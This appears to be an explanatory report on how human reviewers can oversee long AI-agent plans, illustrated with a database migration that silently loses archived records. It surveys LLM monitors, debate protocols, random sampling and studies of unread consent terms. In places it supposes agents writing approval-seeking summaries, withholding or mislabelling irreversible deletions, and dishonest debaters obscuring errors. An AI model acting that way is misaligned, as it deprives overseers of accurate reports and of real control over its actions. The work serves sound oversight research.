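An algorithm that looks for the shortest explanation may not produce the kind people give. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people recruited online to explain why one plan was worse than another, or why a restriction made a task impossible. The study used two questions on each of four tasks, which involved deliveries, a satellite, house building and a rover.

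In the delivery task, a driver takes meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer. In an unrefrigerated truck, the meat spoils after 21 minutes, so the driver has to take a slower route that visits the butcher first. Without the spoilage rule, the trip would be as fast as in a refrigerated truck, so the rule explains the difference.

Krarup and colleagues applied this test to every explanation. They took the detail that the participant had mentioned out of both versions of the problem and checked whether the gap between the plans closed. They also checked whether the original plan's quality stayed the same, because cancelling all the deliveries would also make the two trucks equal without explaining anything.

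The 20 people wrote 160 explanations, 123 of which gave a cause rather than only describing how the plans differed. The researchers found 265 simplifications in 151 of the explanations. Of these, 159 (60%) closed the gap completely, and 127 of those also left the original plan's quality unchanged. Another 58 closed part of the gap, and 48 had no effect on it. For example, several people blamed the time a satellite takes to switch on a second instrument, although the satellite can do other things while the instrument switches on.

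The researchers had expected people to give a single reason, but only 71 of the 151 explanations did, and the rest combined two to five. A program that always gives the shortest explanation might therefore seem incomplete to some readers. The percentages are less certain than the researchers' significance tests imply, because each person wrote eight explanations and the tests treat them as independent. The study also shows how people write explanations, which may differ from what helps them review a plan.

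A manager could still find the hazard in the database plan by adding the restriction "every customer record must survive", asking for a new plan, and comparing the two. If the agent's model keeps track of the archived accounts, the new plan will copy them or keep the snapshots, and this difference will show that the original plan broke the restriction. The manager would have to think of the restriction, but wouldn't have to suspect stage 2 or stage 5.

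### What sets one plan apart

Some methods summarize a plan without waiting for a question. Myers (2006), in *Metatheoretic Plan Summarization and Comparison*, describes plans in terms that matter to the people who use them. Someone who knows the field first labels the planner's building blocks in three ways:

- the type of activity, such as reconnaissance or refuelling
- qualities such as speed, cost and risk, each low, medium or high
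- roles, such as which team leads an assault or which place serves as the base

The program then lists the labels that apply to a plan and compares them with other plans' labels. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Myers tested this on nine military plans for rescuing hostages. Two medium-sized plans filled dozens of lines each, but the comparison showed at once that one included refuelling while the other suppressed enemy air defences. One used a satellite for reconnaissance and the other used a ground team. The program could also identify what was unique to a plan, including the absence of an activity that every other plan had.

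A distance measure based on the same labels put simple variants of a plan 0.08 to 0.15 apart and two strategically different plans 0.31 apart. This suggests that the labels capture meaningful differences, but it is not evidence that a commander would choose better with them.

For the database plan, one role could be "records copied". If the company's earlier moves all had "all accounts" in that role, "active accounts" would stand out. Deleting old snapshots would not stand out, because most database moves end with that step.

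Myers's summary of qualities would hide a high-risk step because it averages scores across the whole plan, counting low as 0, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. If one of the 25 steps has a high risk of losing data and the other 24 have a low risk, the average is 0.04, which is low. A reviewer needs to see the highest risk in the plan and the step it comes from.

Myers acknowledges that a program can't easily tell which differences matter. Replacing one team with another of the same kind makes little difference, but using a different kind changes what the plan can do. Comparing roles also becomes less useful in long plans, where the same role appears in unrelated places.

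### Moments when the choice matters most

HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir published in 2018, chooses short clips of an agent's behaviour for a person to watch. They tried it on the video game Pac-Man. It applies to agents that estimate a value Q(s, a) for every action a they could take in a situation s, meaning the total reward they expect from then on. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which uses HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline, gives the formula for a situation's importance:

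I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

A situation is important if the worst available action would be much worse than the best. The program keeps the most important situations, with a few moments before and after each. A variant compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two, to avoid filling the summary with near-identical clips.

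*I Don't Think So* (2021) reports that Amir and Amir's study and a later one both found that these summaries help people understand what an agent can do. But if two agents behave alike in the most important situations, such as escaping from danger, their summaries would look much the same even if the agents differed greatly in overall ability. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that such measures tend to select extreme behaviour. A related method selects situations in which one action is far better than the others. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that people who saw these situations trusted the agent about as much as its performance deserved.

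The main difficulty for review is that the values are the agent's own estimates. Suppose the agent expects a wrong choice at the cutover to cost $50,000 and deleting the snapshots to save $50 in storage. The cutover then has an importance of 50,000 and the deletion 50, so the summary would probably omit the deletion. If the agent had counted the $100,000 loss of the archived accounts, the deletion would have had an importance of 99,950, but the agent would then have kept the snapshots. The criterion is therefore good at showing dangers that the agent knows about and avoids, but poor at showing those it has overlooked.

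### Asking about choices nobody has made

Another method is to show the user consequential decisions that the agent made by itself. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (October 2026), Sun, Yan and colleagues use a second language model, the monitor, to find these decisions. Ordinary code first sorts the agent's records into small units. In a history of the agent's work, each unit links a request to the agent's action and the result, with a reference to the original text. The monitor then reads these units and lists the decisions that the user should check.

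Sun and colleagues tested eight models on three sets of 100 software tasks. In the first set, the researchers deleted requirements from a task's documentation, and the monitor had to spot choices in the code that the remaining text did not settle. In the second, they changed the code to break a documented rule while still passing the existing tests. The third consisted of real sessions in which a user later objected to a decision, and the monitor had to find that decision using only the history before the objection. The table gives the scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0 to 1.

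| Test | Identifying the decision: original records | Identifying the decision: sorted records | Finding the evidence: original records | Finding the evidence: sorted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing requirements | 0.456 | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.569 |
| Changed code | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0.464 | 0.671 |
| Later objections | 0.480 | 0.493 | 0.550 | 0.610 |

Sorting the records mostly helped this model find the evidence and did less to help it understand the decision. Long records remained difficult. Across three models reading the original records of real sessions, the monitor found relevant evidence in 67% of cases in the shortest third and 42% in the longest. Sorting added about 11 percentage points in the longest third.

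The third test is the closest to ordinary use, but its correct answers come from users' objections, so it can't show whether a monitor would catch a decision that no user noticed. The loss of the archived accounts, for example, might go unnoticed until the next audit.

The researchers also connected the monitor to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one, the plan called for improving a system measured by both accuracy and recall (the share of relevant cases it finds) but didn't specify which mattered more. The monitor asked the user, who chose accuracy. Asking at the planning stage lets the user settle such a choice before other work depends on it. In the other four, the monitor found problems in the agent's code or results, such as validation data that had leaked into training. Without the monitor, Codex disclosed none of the five problems. Five cases are too few to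 show how often a monitor would help or interrupt people needlessly.

This approach could prevent the loss in the database plan even if the monitor never looked at stage 5. "Move our customer records" doesn't specify whether to include archived accounts, so the monitor could ask, and a manager who thinks of tax audits would probably say yes. The list of assumptions in the Magentic-UI experiments served a similar purpose, but readers had to notice for themselves which assumption mattered. Asking could still fail to prevent the loss if the agent added that the archived accounts were safe in the snapshots. The manager might then agree to leave them out, and action 95 would delete them.

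### Four criteria on the database plan

These methods use different criteria, so they would highlight different parts of the database plan for the reviewer. Several researchers recommend asking for approval when an action is irreversible, and irreversibility can also be a criterion for choosing what to show.

| Criterion | What it would bring to the top | What it would miss | Input it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
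| Reader's knowledge | For a manager who asks about the cutover, the reason for stopping new entries | Actions 23 and 95, unless the reviewer asks about archived accounts | A model of the task and a list of facts the reader may not know |
| Importance of the choice | The cutover, where a mistake could lose new entries | Actions 23 and 95, which the agent counts as small savings | The value of each possible choice |
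| Irreversibility | Action 95, which deletes the snapshots | Action 23, because the agent can repeat the copy while the snapshots exist | Which actions nobody can undo |
| Departure from the usual | Action 23, which copies only active accounts | Action 95, which is routine | A set of comparable earlier plans |

None of the four identifies the joint harm of stages 2 and 5, because each applies to one action or one question at a time. Irreversibility comes close, but whether a company can undo an action depends on the rest of the plan. For example, the company can undo leaving out the archived accounts until it takes action 95, after which it can undo neither.

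Each method fails differently when its input is wrong. If the agent overestimates what the reviewer knows, it will leave out an explanation that the reviewer needs. If it undervalues the archived accounts, the importance ranking will put the deletion near the bottom, even if the calculation is exact. A list of irreversible actions will omit a deletion that the agent has labelled "archive", and a cautious list that includes every overwritten temporary file will make the important deletion hard to notice. Comparison with earlier plans fails if the company's previous moves also dropped archived accounts, since the mistake will then look normal. It also fails if the company has never moved a database before, because there are no earlier plans to compare.

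Combining the irreversibility and departure-from-the-usual criteria would help the most here. Suppose each criterion selects five of the 100 actions, with no overlap. The reviewer would see ten actions, including 23 and 95, and have 45 pairs to consider instead of 4,950. The reviewer would still have to connect the two actions, but both would be on the same short page.

A program could also make the connection itself. A planner can use summaries of abstract tasks to find every potential conflict between those tasks (Clement, 2006). Given the rule that every customer record must survive, the program could show the reviewer "may leave some records only in the snapshots" from stage 2 next to "may delete the snapshots" from stage 5.

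When the agent supplies the input, its blind spots carry over into the display. This particularly affects importance and any estimate of a branch's value of information that relies on the agent's own estimates. For the other half of the comparison, a company can use its own list of deletions and records of earlier moves. Each could flag one of the two actions even if the agent had missed the hazard.

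## Who decides which parts are opened

If a company keeps its own list of deletions, the agent can't decide whether the reviewer learns that action 95 is a deletion. Someone or something also has to determine which other lines the reviewer reads. The agent can do this through the summary it writes, the reviewer by choosing which lines to open, or a second AI system by criticizing the plan. The company can also use a lottery or a fixed rule.

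### When the agent writes the summary

The agent that wrote a plan knows it best and can summarize it in seconds. For most plans, this is probably the best summary a reviewer could get with so little effort. But the agent may be wrong about what matters, or have a reason, not necessarily a malicious one, to withhold something. For example, if a developer trains an agent on whether people approve its plans, the agent may well learn to write summaries that get approved.

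The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument in 1981 that sellers who can't lie about the quality of their goods shouldn't benefit from staying silent about it. Suppose five agents have plans that would lose 0%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% of a company's records, and each can report its true figure or leave it out. If they all leave it out, a reviewer will assume the average, 2%, so the agents at 0% and 1% do better by reporting. The average among the rest is then 3%, so the agent at 2% reports too. That raises the average to 3.5%, so the agent at 3% reports, and only the worst plan comes without a figure. Economists call this unravelling, and it lets the reviewer assume the worst about any plan with a missing figure.

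Voluntary disclosure can fail when some reviewers don't infer that a missing figure is a bad one. Suppose half of them assume 2% whenever a figure is missing. If the agents whose figures are 3% and 4% both stay silent, attentive reviewers suspect 3.5% and inattentive ones 2%, for an average of 2.75%. That is below 3%, so even the agent at 3% is better off silent, and the two worst plans both go unreported. Jin, Luca and Martin found a similar result in laboratory games published in 2021. People with bad news often withheld it, and recipients weren't suspicious enough of their silence.

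The reviewer also has to know that there was something to report. A five-line summary of 100 actions omits nearly everything, most of it harmless. An agent that overlooked the danger to the archived accounts would write the same summary as one that noticed it and kept quiet. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop when the audience can't tell these cases apart. A company can partly fix this by making the agent answer set questions, such as "Does any action delete the last copy of a record?", with "yes", "no" or "not checked", so that a blank answer is easy to see.

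Set questions don't control how the agent groups and names its steps, and a grouping can hide a detail even when the designer means well. *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (Cranor, 2013) describes a table of privacy practices that Cranor's group designed to resemble a food nutrition label. An early version displayed every practice separately and overwhelmed people, so the group merged similar types of data. They put political and religious affiliations under "preferences", along with the messages people post on a site. Cranor accepts that a user might care deeply about one type of data in a group but not the others.

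Merging can also make a practice look worse than it is. Cranor's example is a very short format for describing how websites use cookies, the small files that sites store on a visitor's computer. The format combined all of a site's data types and purposes in one list, so a site that shared anonymous preferences but kept contact details private appeared to share both.

"Clear old storage" merges actions in the same way. It accurately describes all four actions beneath it, and the reviewer can open the line at any time. Assuming the worst about withheld information doesn't protect the reviewer here, because the agent hasn't withheld anything.

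### When the reviewer opens the lines

Drill-down lets the reviewer choose which parts to open, and the reviewer doesn't share the agent's blind spots. A manager who remembers last year's tax audit could open stage 2 for a reason the agent would never have predicted. People also like having the choice. In *Consumer perspectives on simplified, layered consent* (2022), members of the public strongly supported a three-page clinical trial consent form with further detail in a second layer. They valued being able to pick what was relevant to them, and to sign after reading only the first layer if it seemed sufficient.

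Regulators have favoured the same design for privacy policies since the early 2000s. A layered policy has a short first page with standard headings and a link to the full text. European data protection authorities published instructions for writing one, and Australia's privacy commissioner released a layered policy in 2006 as a model for other organizations. The European authorities repeated the advice in their 2018 guidelines and said the first layer should include the uses of data that affect people most or might surprise them.

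In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues tested how well people find information in such a policy. In late 2008, each of 749 internet users read one version of a policy from one of six companies, with the company renamed "Acme", and answered questions about it. The questions included whether the policy provided a link for leaving the company's email marketing list and whether it allowed the company to use the reader's phone number for telemarketing. Three of the companies' policies had a layered version.

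| Correct answers | Opt-out link, full text | Opt-out link, layered | Telemarketing, full text | Telemarketing, layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 18% | 41% | 16% |
| IBM | 29% | 19% | 42% | 33% |
| O'Reilly | 93% | 92% | 26% | 34% |

Across all the companies, people answered the telemarketing question in 5.7 minutes with a layered policy and 8.2 minutes with the full text, but 28% answered correctly with a layered policy, compared with 39% with the full text. Each question had three possible answers, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Readers still rated the layered policies slightly easier to understand than the others.

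Some policies were so vague about telemarketing that "does not say" was arguably a correct answer. If it is counted as correct, the difference between formats on that question is no longer statistically significant.

The gap between O'Reilly and the other two on the opt-out question is more informative than the averages. McDonald and colleagues wrote O'Reilly's layered version themselves, and it included the opt-out instructions. Microsoft's had only a link called "Web form", and readers had to click it to learn what it was for. So even with drill-down, whoever wrote the first page made much of the decision about which parts readers opened.

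The telemarketing answers also bear on unravelling. Microsoft and IBM both allowed telemarketing, so a reader who found nothing about it on the first page and assumed the worst would have correctly answered "yes". Only 16% and 33% of readers, respectively, answered correctly. Many of the rest may have chosen "does not say", which is a fair description of the first page, but the design relied on them to click through to the full text.

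McDonald and colleagues concluded from the wrong answers that few people clicked past the first page, but they give no count. Cranor, who worked on the same study, adds that readers couldn't tell when they needed to click, since the first page didn't show what was missing from it.

### How often people drill down

Kirkby, Calvert and colleagues (2013), in *Informing Potential Participants about Research*, gave a three-level information sheet to 44 people who were considering a study of blood pressure monitoring. The sheet opened with a list of questions, such as "Risks" and "Expenses", each with a short answer. Below that, most questions had the text of the standard sheet approved by an ethics committee, and some had further detail at a third level. A database recorded what each person opened.

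| Deepest level opened under any question | People |
|---|---|
| None | 18 (41%) |
| Short answer | 18 (41%) |
| Standard text | 4 (9%) |
| Further detail | 4 (9%) |

The median reading time was 57 seconds. Half of the people opened the short answer about risks, and seven of the 44 went on to the standard text on risks. Nobody read the standard text on what would happen during the study or on how to leave it. In an earlier experiment by Antoniou and colleagues, which Kirkby and colleagues summarize, between 9% and 18% of people reached the standard level.

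Leaving the lines closed did little harm here. On a test of understanding, people who had read nothing scored about 11 out of 15, roughly the same as those who had received the complete sheet. Kirkby and colleagues think those who had read nothing answered from general knowledge, such as that medical research is confidential, and suggest that a sheet might need to point out only what departs from normal expectations. The study was also low-risk, and a nurse would explain it to everyone before they finally agreed, whereas someone approving a database plan may be the last person to see it before the agent runs it.

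Kirkby and colleagues also found that people didn't accurately remember what they had opened. A company that wants to know how its reviewers use an expandable view should record their clicks rather than rely on asking them.

Some people don't notice that there is a second layer. In *Testing and Practical Implementation* (2023), six of the ten people asked to find information in an electronic consent form couldn't promptly find the part that needed an extra click. The designers added a button and icons, which did not help in the next round of tests. In *How Should Debriefing Be Undertaken in Web-Based Studies?* (2012), fewer than 10% of about 12,000 people clicked on links to the results of a study they had taken part in. But those people had no decision left to make, so they had less reason to look than a reviewer has.

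In *Randomized study of two different consent procedures on recall*, Ulfsdotter Gunnarsson, Collier and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 2,437 people interested in an online alcohol programme to one of two consent forms. One form presented everything on a single page. The other required people to click links to read how the researchers would handle their personal data, analyse it and report the results. About 90% of each group consented. Two months later, the people who had needed to click remembered less about how their data would be handled, such as whom to contact with a complaint. The groups did not differ markedly in their recall of the analysis and reporting, which was also behind a link.

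Only about half of the participants answered the later questions, and Ulfsdotter Gunnarsson and colleagues did not record who clicked. What people remember after two months is also a poor measure of what they understood when they decided. But the trial suggests that moving information one click away can cause people to miss some of it, even when the form includes an instruction to click.

### Who decides when the reviewer is overloaded

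A reviewer who opens few parts of a plan still has the right to refuse it. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole called this right formal authority and distinguished it from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate can each put effort into learning which of several projects are good. Some projects are disastrous, so an uninformed superior won't pick a project at random. A superior who is informed makes the choice. If only the subordinate is informed, the superior does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, provided their interests are close enough.

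Let E be the chance that the superior becomes informed and e the chance that the subordinate does. The subordinate then effectively decides in this share of cases:

(1 − E) × e

An agent nearly always knows more about its own plan than the reviewer does, so we can treat e as 1. If a reviewer with five plans a day learns enough to judge half of them independently, E is 50% and the agent effectively decides the other half. If the company sends the same reviewer 25 plans a day and E falls to 10%, the agent effectively decides 90% of them, even though the rules haven't changed and a person still approves every plan.

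Aghion and Tirole argue that a superior may gain from being too busy to interfere, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for good projects. That advantage seems weaker for an AI agent, which will usually work just as hard on a plan whether or not it expects the reviewer to read it. Whether the superior and subordinate share interests matters more. Deferring to a subordinate is sensible when the two mostly want the same things, and a company that sends reviewers more plans than they can read is relying on its agent to meet that condition.

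Drill-down does not restore real authority by itself, because the reviewer still relies on the agent's line names to decide what to open.

### When an opposing AI chooses the branch

A second AI system has time to read all 100 actions in the plan. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. One gives an answer and defends it, and the other attacks it. At each turn, the defender breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the opponent picks the one it considers false. This continues until the claim is small enough for the judge to check directly. If every claim splits into ten, six turns narrow a million elementary claims to one.

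*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses code review as an example. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second challenges a single step, which calls a library of existing code. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library the company runs, which a person can check quickly without understanding the rest of the change.

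Debate suits a cross-branch hazard because the opponent can point to two parts of the plan at once. In the database plan, it might claim that action 95 destroys the last copy of some records. The agent would reply that the new database holds everything, and the opponent would then open action 23. The reviewer would read only two lines out of 100 and would only need to know that the company must keep archived accounts. This is the most attractive arrangement if the opponent finds the hazard, but an opponent that is a copy of the agent may well overlook the archived accounts for the same reason the agent did.

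Experiments offer some support for letting debaters choose what a reviewer sees. In 2024, Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they couldn't read, while two language models argued for different answers. The models could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so the debaters chose which passages the judge saw. Human judges were right 88% of the time, against 60% for people who had only the question. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as judges. Debate helped when only the debaters could see the text, but results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information. In the story experiment, one debater always defended the correct answer and could find support for it in the text, but a plan may have a flaw that nobody has spotted.

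### When nobody can find the false step

An opponent may know that a claim is false and still be unable to find the error. Suppose the agent claims that its plan preserves all 2 million customer records, and supports this with a claim about each of 5,000 conversion rules. The opponent can see that the totals don't match, so at least one rule must drop records. But finding that rule may take more computing time than either system has. Under the rules of the original debate, the opponent must pick one claim to challenge, and it will probably pick a sound one and lose.

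In the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, a dishonest debater can turn an easy question into many hard ones. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the problem arose naturally in earlier experiments. It was missing from the original theory, which assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power.

One solution is to make the defender write out the entire argument in steps a human can judge. An honest debater can then win without an unreasonable amount of computation. But for a software change, this means documenting how and why every piece of the code works, which brings back the length that debate was supposed to avoid.

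Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different debate, between a prover and an estimator:

1. The prover breaks the claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each of them a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and asserts that it is too high or too low.
4. The two debate that smaller claim in the same way, until a person can judge it.

The agent now chooses the branch, whereas in the original debate its opponent did. The agent must use this choice to show that the estimator is wrong about something. In the example, the estimator can give all 5,000 rules a slightly reduced probability without knowing which one is faulty. If the agent doesn't know either, it can't reliably identify an unreasonable probability, and the estimator wins.

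Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover using not much more computation than the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. Suppose a plan is safe only if 100 independent claims are all true. If each claim has a 99.9% probability of being true, the plan has about a 90% probability of being safe, but at 99% per claim that falls to 37%. An estimator could therefore defeat a good plan of this kind by being slightly more doubtful about every claim.

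An honest agent can address this by building a plan that survives a mistake or two, for example by counting the accounts in both databases before deleting anything. An independent check like this is good practice anyway. If an agent can find only unstable arguments for its plan, the protocol rejects the plan even if it is sound. This is the safer error, but it could harm a company with a deadline.

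These guarantees are theorems about training AI systems. They hold on average over many questions, so they establish nothing certain about any single plan. The theory is also still changing. An earlier version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the coauthors found and corrected the mistake.

### Ten actions at random

Choosing which parts to open at random requires no knowledge of the plan and keeps anyone's motives from affecting the choice. The agent can't influence the choice through its wording either, provided the draw takes place after the plan is final. A reviewer who reads 10 of a plan's 100 actions, chosen at random, has a 10% chance of seeing a particular harmful action.

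For the database hazard, the reviewer has to draw both action 23 and action 95. The chance of that is 10/100 × 9/99, or about 0.9%.

| Actions read at random | Chance of reading one particular action | Chance of reading both 23 and 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 25 | 25% | 6.1% |
| 50 | 50% | 24.7% |
| 71 | 71% | 50.2% |

The reviewer must therefore read 71 of the 100 actions, drawn at random, to have an even chance of seeing both action 23 and action 95, and must then connect them. Drawing whole stages makes the actions easier to follow but lowers the odds. Two of the five stages contain 40 actions, and a random pair of stages includes both stage 2 and stage 5 10% of the time. If the 40 actions are drawn separately, they include both 23 and 95 about 16% of the time.

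Random reading does better over a long series of plans. If an agent puts one harmful action in every plan, a reviewer who reads a tenth of each has an 88% chance of finding one within 20 plans, and the company can then stop trusting that agent. If every plan instead contains a two-action hazard, the chance is only 17%. In both cases the earlier plans have already run, which is acceptable if the harm is a misspelled heading but not if it is the loss of the only copy of some records.

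The chance that a random draw includes a harmful action also depends on what counts as one action. If an agent splits its routine work into smaller pieces, even without meaning to affect the draw, 100 actions could become 1,000, and the chance that ten randomly drawn actions include a particular harmful one would fall from 10% to 1%. A company can prevent this by drawing from a list that its own software makes, such as the commands that will actually run.

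### Rules and the people who label the steps

A fixed rule, such as "always open irreversible steps", uses the reviewer's time far better than random selection if the important steps are few and easy to recognize. It also works for a reviewer who doesn't know where to look. In McDonald and colleagues' study, one format required every company to state whether it did telemarketing. For the three companies in the table above, about 67% of readers answered the telemarketing question correctly with that format, versus about 35% with the full text and 28% with the layered policy. The researchers had printed that format's whole report as one page because people rarely expanded it in earlier tests.

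The writers still had some influence over what readers found. Two of the companies had identical practices on email marketing, yet 79% of readers found the opt-out link in one report and 51% in the other. The report with the higher figure repeated the link in a free-text passage at the end.

A rule that reviewers must see irreversible steps would bring action 95 to the reviewer only if somebody has labelled it irreversible. If the agent does the labelling, it can again decide what the reviewer sees, which the rule was meant to prevent. Honest labellers also make mistakes. Cranor reports that companies describing the privacy practices of their commercial websites often used a label meant for data that government agencies keep for historical purposes required by law, apparently because they had misunderstood it.

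Labels become less reliable when something depends on them. Microsoft's Internet Explorer could block cookies from sites whose short privacy labels were missing or unsatisfactory, and the sites wrote those labels themselves. In 2010, Leon, Cranor and colleagues checked the labels of 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176. Thousands of the sites used the same invalid label, which others had recommended for getting past the browser's rule. Many of the people who copied it probably just wanted their site to work.

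An agent could also mislabel the deletion of snapshots just because it is under pressure to finish. The company's own list of deletions is a safer basis for the rule than the agent's labels, although it may miss a deletion inside an unfamiliar program.

Random sampling can help check the labels. Suppose the agent marks 95 of the 100 actions as reversible, and a reviewer examines ten of those 95 at random. If ten of the 95 labels are wrong, the reviewer has a 69% chance of finding at least one and learning that the labels can't be trusted. If only the label on action 95 is wrong, the chance of finding it is about 11%.

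## What unread contracts show about approval by click

Even an accurate label doesn't help a reviewer who approves the plan without reading it. Most people have clicked "I agree" this way under the terms of a website or program, and researchers have measured how rarely anyone reads those terms first. Approving an agent's plan is similar in some ways, because someone else wrote the text, it is long, and the person mostly wants what comes after the click.

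### One or two shoppers in a thousand

A software licence is a contract that sets out what buyers may do with a program and what the seller owes them if it fails. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) used records from US households that let a research company log every web page they visited. In January 2007, 45,091 of these households visited the website of at least one of 66 software companies that offered the licence online but didn't make buyers open it.

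People opened a licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to the companies that sold software. Many visitors were probably only browsing, so Bakos and colleagues also looked at those who started to pay. They combined each person's visits to a company over the month, and 6 of the 3,534 combined visits that reached the checkout (0.17%) included a look at the licence. Few of those who opened a licence can have read much of it, because the median time spent on it was 29 seconds, and the licences averaged 2,277 words, which take eight to ten minutes to read. The published version, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), covers 90 companies and again reports a rate of one or two shoppers in every 1,000.

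People seem to use some judgment about when to open a licence. Bakos and colleagues found that people were more likely to open those of small companies and free programs, where they had more reason to be suspicious.

Surveys are less reliable evidence. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), a review for the British government, cites surveys in which the share of internet users who claimed to read such documents ranged from 1% to 65%.

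People can't realistically read every privacy policy they accept. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that reading privacy policies would take each American about 200 hours a year, or five 40-hour weeks. They valued the time lost to word-for-word reading at $781 billion a year. Similarly, a reviewer may have time for any one plan but not for all of them, and a company can miss this if it counts only the minutes each plan needs.

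### A first-born child as payment

The shopping records don't show whether buyers would have objected to anything in the licences they left unread. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) wrote terms of service that almost anyone would object to, and invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment.

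The students could accept the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% did. Everyone then had to open the terms of service, which should have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read. On average, they spent 51 seconds on them. 93% accepted the terms, and 98% missed the objectionable clauses. Those who declined had spent about 90 seconds longer on the terms.

*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) is a follow-up study of 500 people aged 50 or over. It found that 77.6% accepted the privacy policy without opening it, and 83.4% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ". Participants thought they were evaluating a website before its launch, and were told in the invitation that they could delete their account afterwards. This gave them less reason to worry than someone joining a real service, and anyone who noticed the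 kidney clause may have taken it for a joke.

More people look at contract terms when the terms are already in front of them. The Behavioural Insights Team describes an experiment by Elshout and colleagues with 9,953 people. When people had to click to see the terms of a mock website, 9.4% opened them. This rose to 19.8% when a message told them reading would take less than five minutes. When the website displayed the terms by default, 77.9% said they had at least scanned them, though this figure is self-reported.

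The appearance of a request also affects whether people accept it. In 2010, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell reported a field experiment in which about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool saw different versions of a consent dialog. The more the dialog looked like a licence agreement, the more likely people were to accept it, presumably because they had learned to click such boxes away. A plan shown as a block of text above an "Approve" button may well trigger the same habit.

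### The case against mandated disclosure

Governments often respond to unfair fine print by requiring sellers to disclose more. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in 2011 that this method generally fails and that better drafting can't fix it. Long disclosures overload readers, and people encounter so many disclosures that even if each were shorter, the total may still be too much to read.

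Some defenders of free contracting reply that most buyers don't need to read the terms. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that a seller who can't tell readers from non-readers has to offer everyone the same terms. If enough buyers read the terms and reject bad ones, the seller does better by offering good terms to all. Economists and judges have often used this "informed minority" argument against regulation.

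The more the fairer terms cost the seller, the larger the minority has to be. Suppose 1,000 people want a $100 program that costs nothing to copy, and fairer terms would cost the seller $20 a copy. With the fairer terms, all 1,000 people buy and the seller makes $80,000. With the harsher terms, those who read them leave, and the seller makes $100 from each person who doesn't. The fairer terms therefore make the seller more money only if more than 200 of the 1,000 people read. If only one or two do, the fairer terms would have to cost less than 10 or 20 cents a copy.

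Bakos and colleagues estimated the $20 from the price of a year's technical support. The estimate is rough, but they found so few readers that a much lower figure would lead to the same conclusion. They also checked whether shoppers learned about licences elsewhere. Across 148,552 visits, only three shoppers opened a page about licence terms on any of 25 popular review and news sites. This doesn't prove that licences are unfair, since a seller may treat customers well to protect its reputation. But informed readers are very unlikely to be what keeps sellers fair in this market.

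The argument also requires readers to reject bad terms. Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* found that software shoppers who read the licence were equally likely to buy regardless of how one-sided it was. Displaying the licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it.

### Showing only the surprises

In 2014, Ian Ayres and Alan Schwartz proposed a way to make disclosure much shorter. Sellers would survey customers about what they believed a contract contained, then list only the terms that were worse than expected in a standard warning box. Readers would no longer have to search for the few terms that mattered among the many they could have guessed.

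Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton tested such a box with 1,484 people, according to the Behavioural Insights Team. They asked participants to share sensitive personal information with an invented company that said in its policy that it would be irresponsible with it. Participants who saw a box with only the five most unexpected practices answered an average of 1.53 of five questions about the policy correctly, while those who saw other versions averaged fewer than one. But the groups shared their information at similar rates.

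This result is discouraging for simplification. But people who saw the box still got most of the questions wrong, so the experiment doesn't clearly show how people would behave if they understood the warning.

In an earlier experiment by Good and colleagues, also in the review, a summary did change decisions. The 222 participants were installing programs that came with unwanted advertising or spyware. When they had only the full licence, 17% cancelled the installation. When they saw a short summary first, 56% did, and when they saw it after installing, 62% removed the program. Perhaps people cared more about their own computers than about their survey answers, but neither experiment was designed to explain the difference.

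### Slides, timed pages and quizzes

If people won't read voluntarily, a website can slow them down and test them. Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, tried this with 293 parents of children aged 3 to 8. The parents read the privacy policy of a children's learning website, answered six questions from memory, and decided whether to consent. To pass, they needed five correct answers.

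The researchers presented the policy in six ways. In three of them, parents who failed the quiz on the policy had to review it again and retake the quiz, and could consent only if they passed.

| How the policy appeared | Parents | Passed first time | Median time on the policy | Median time including the quiz | Passed on the second try | Median time for the second try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
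| Plain text | 46 | 17% | 10 s | 122 s | – | – |
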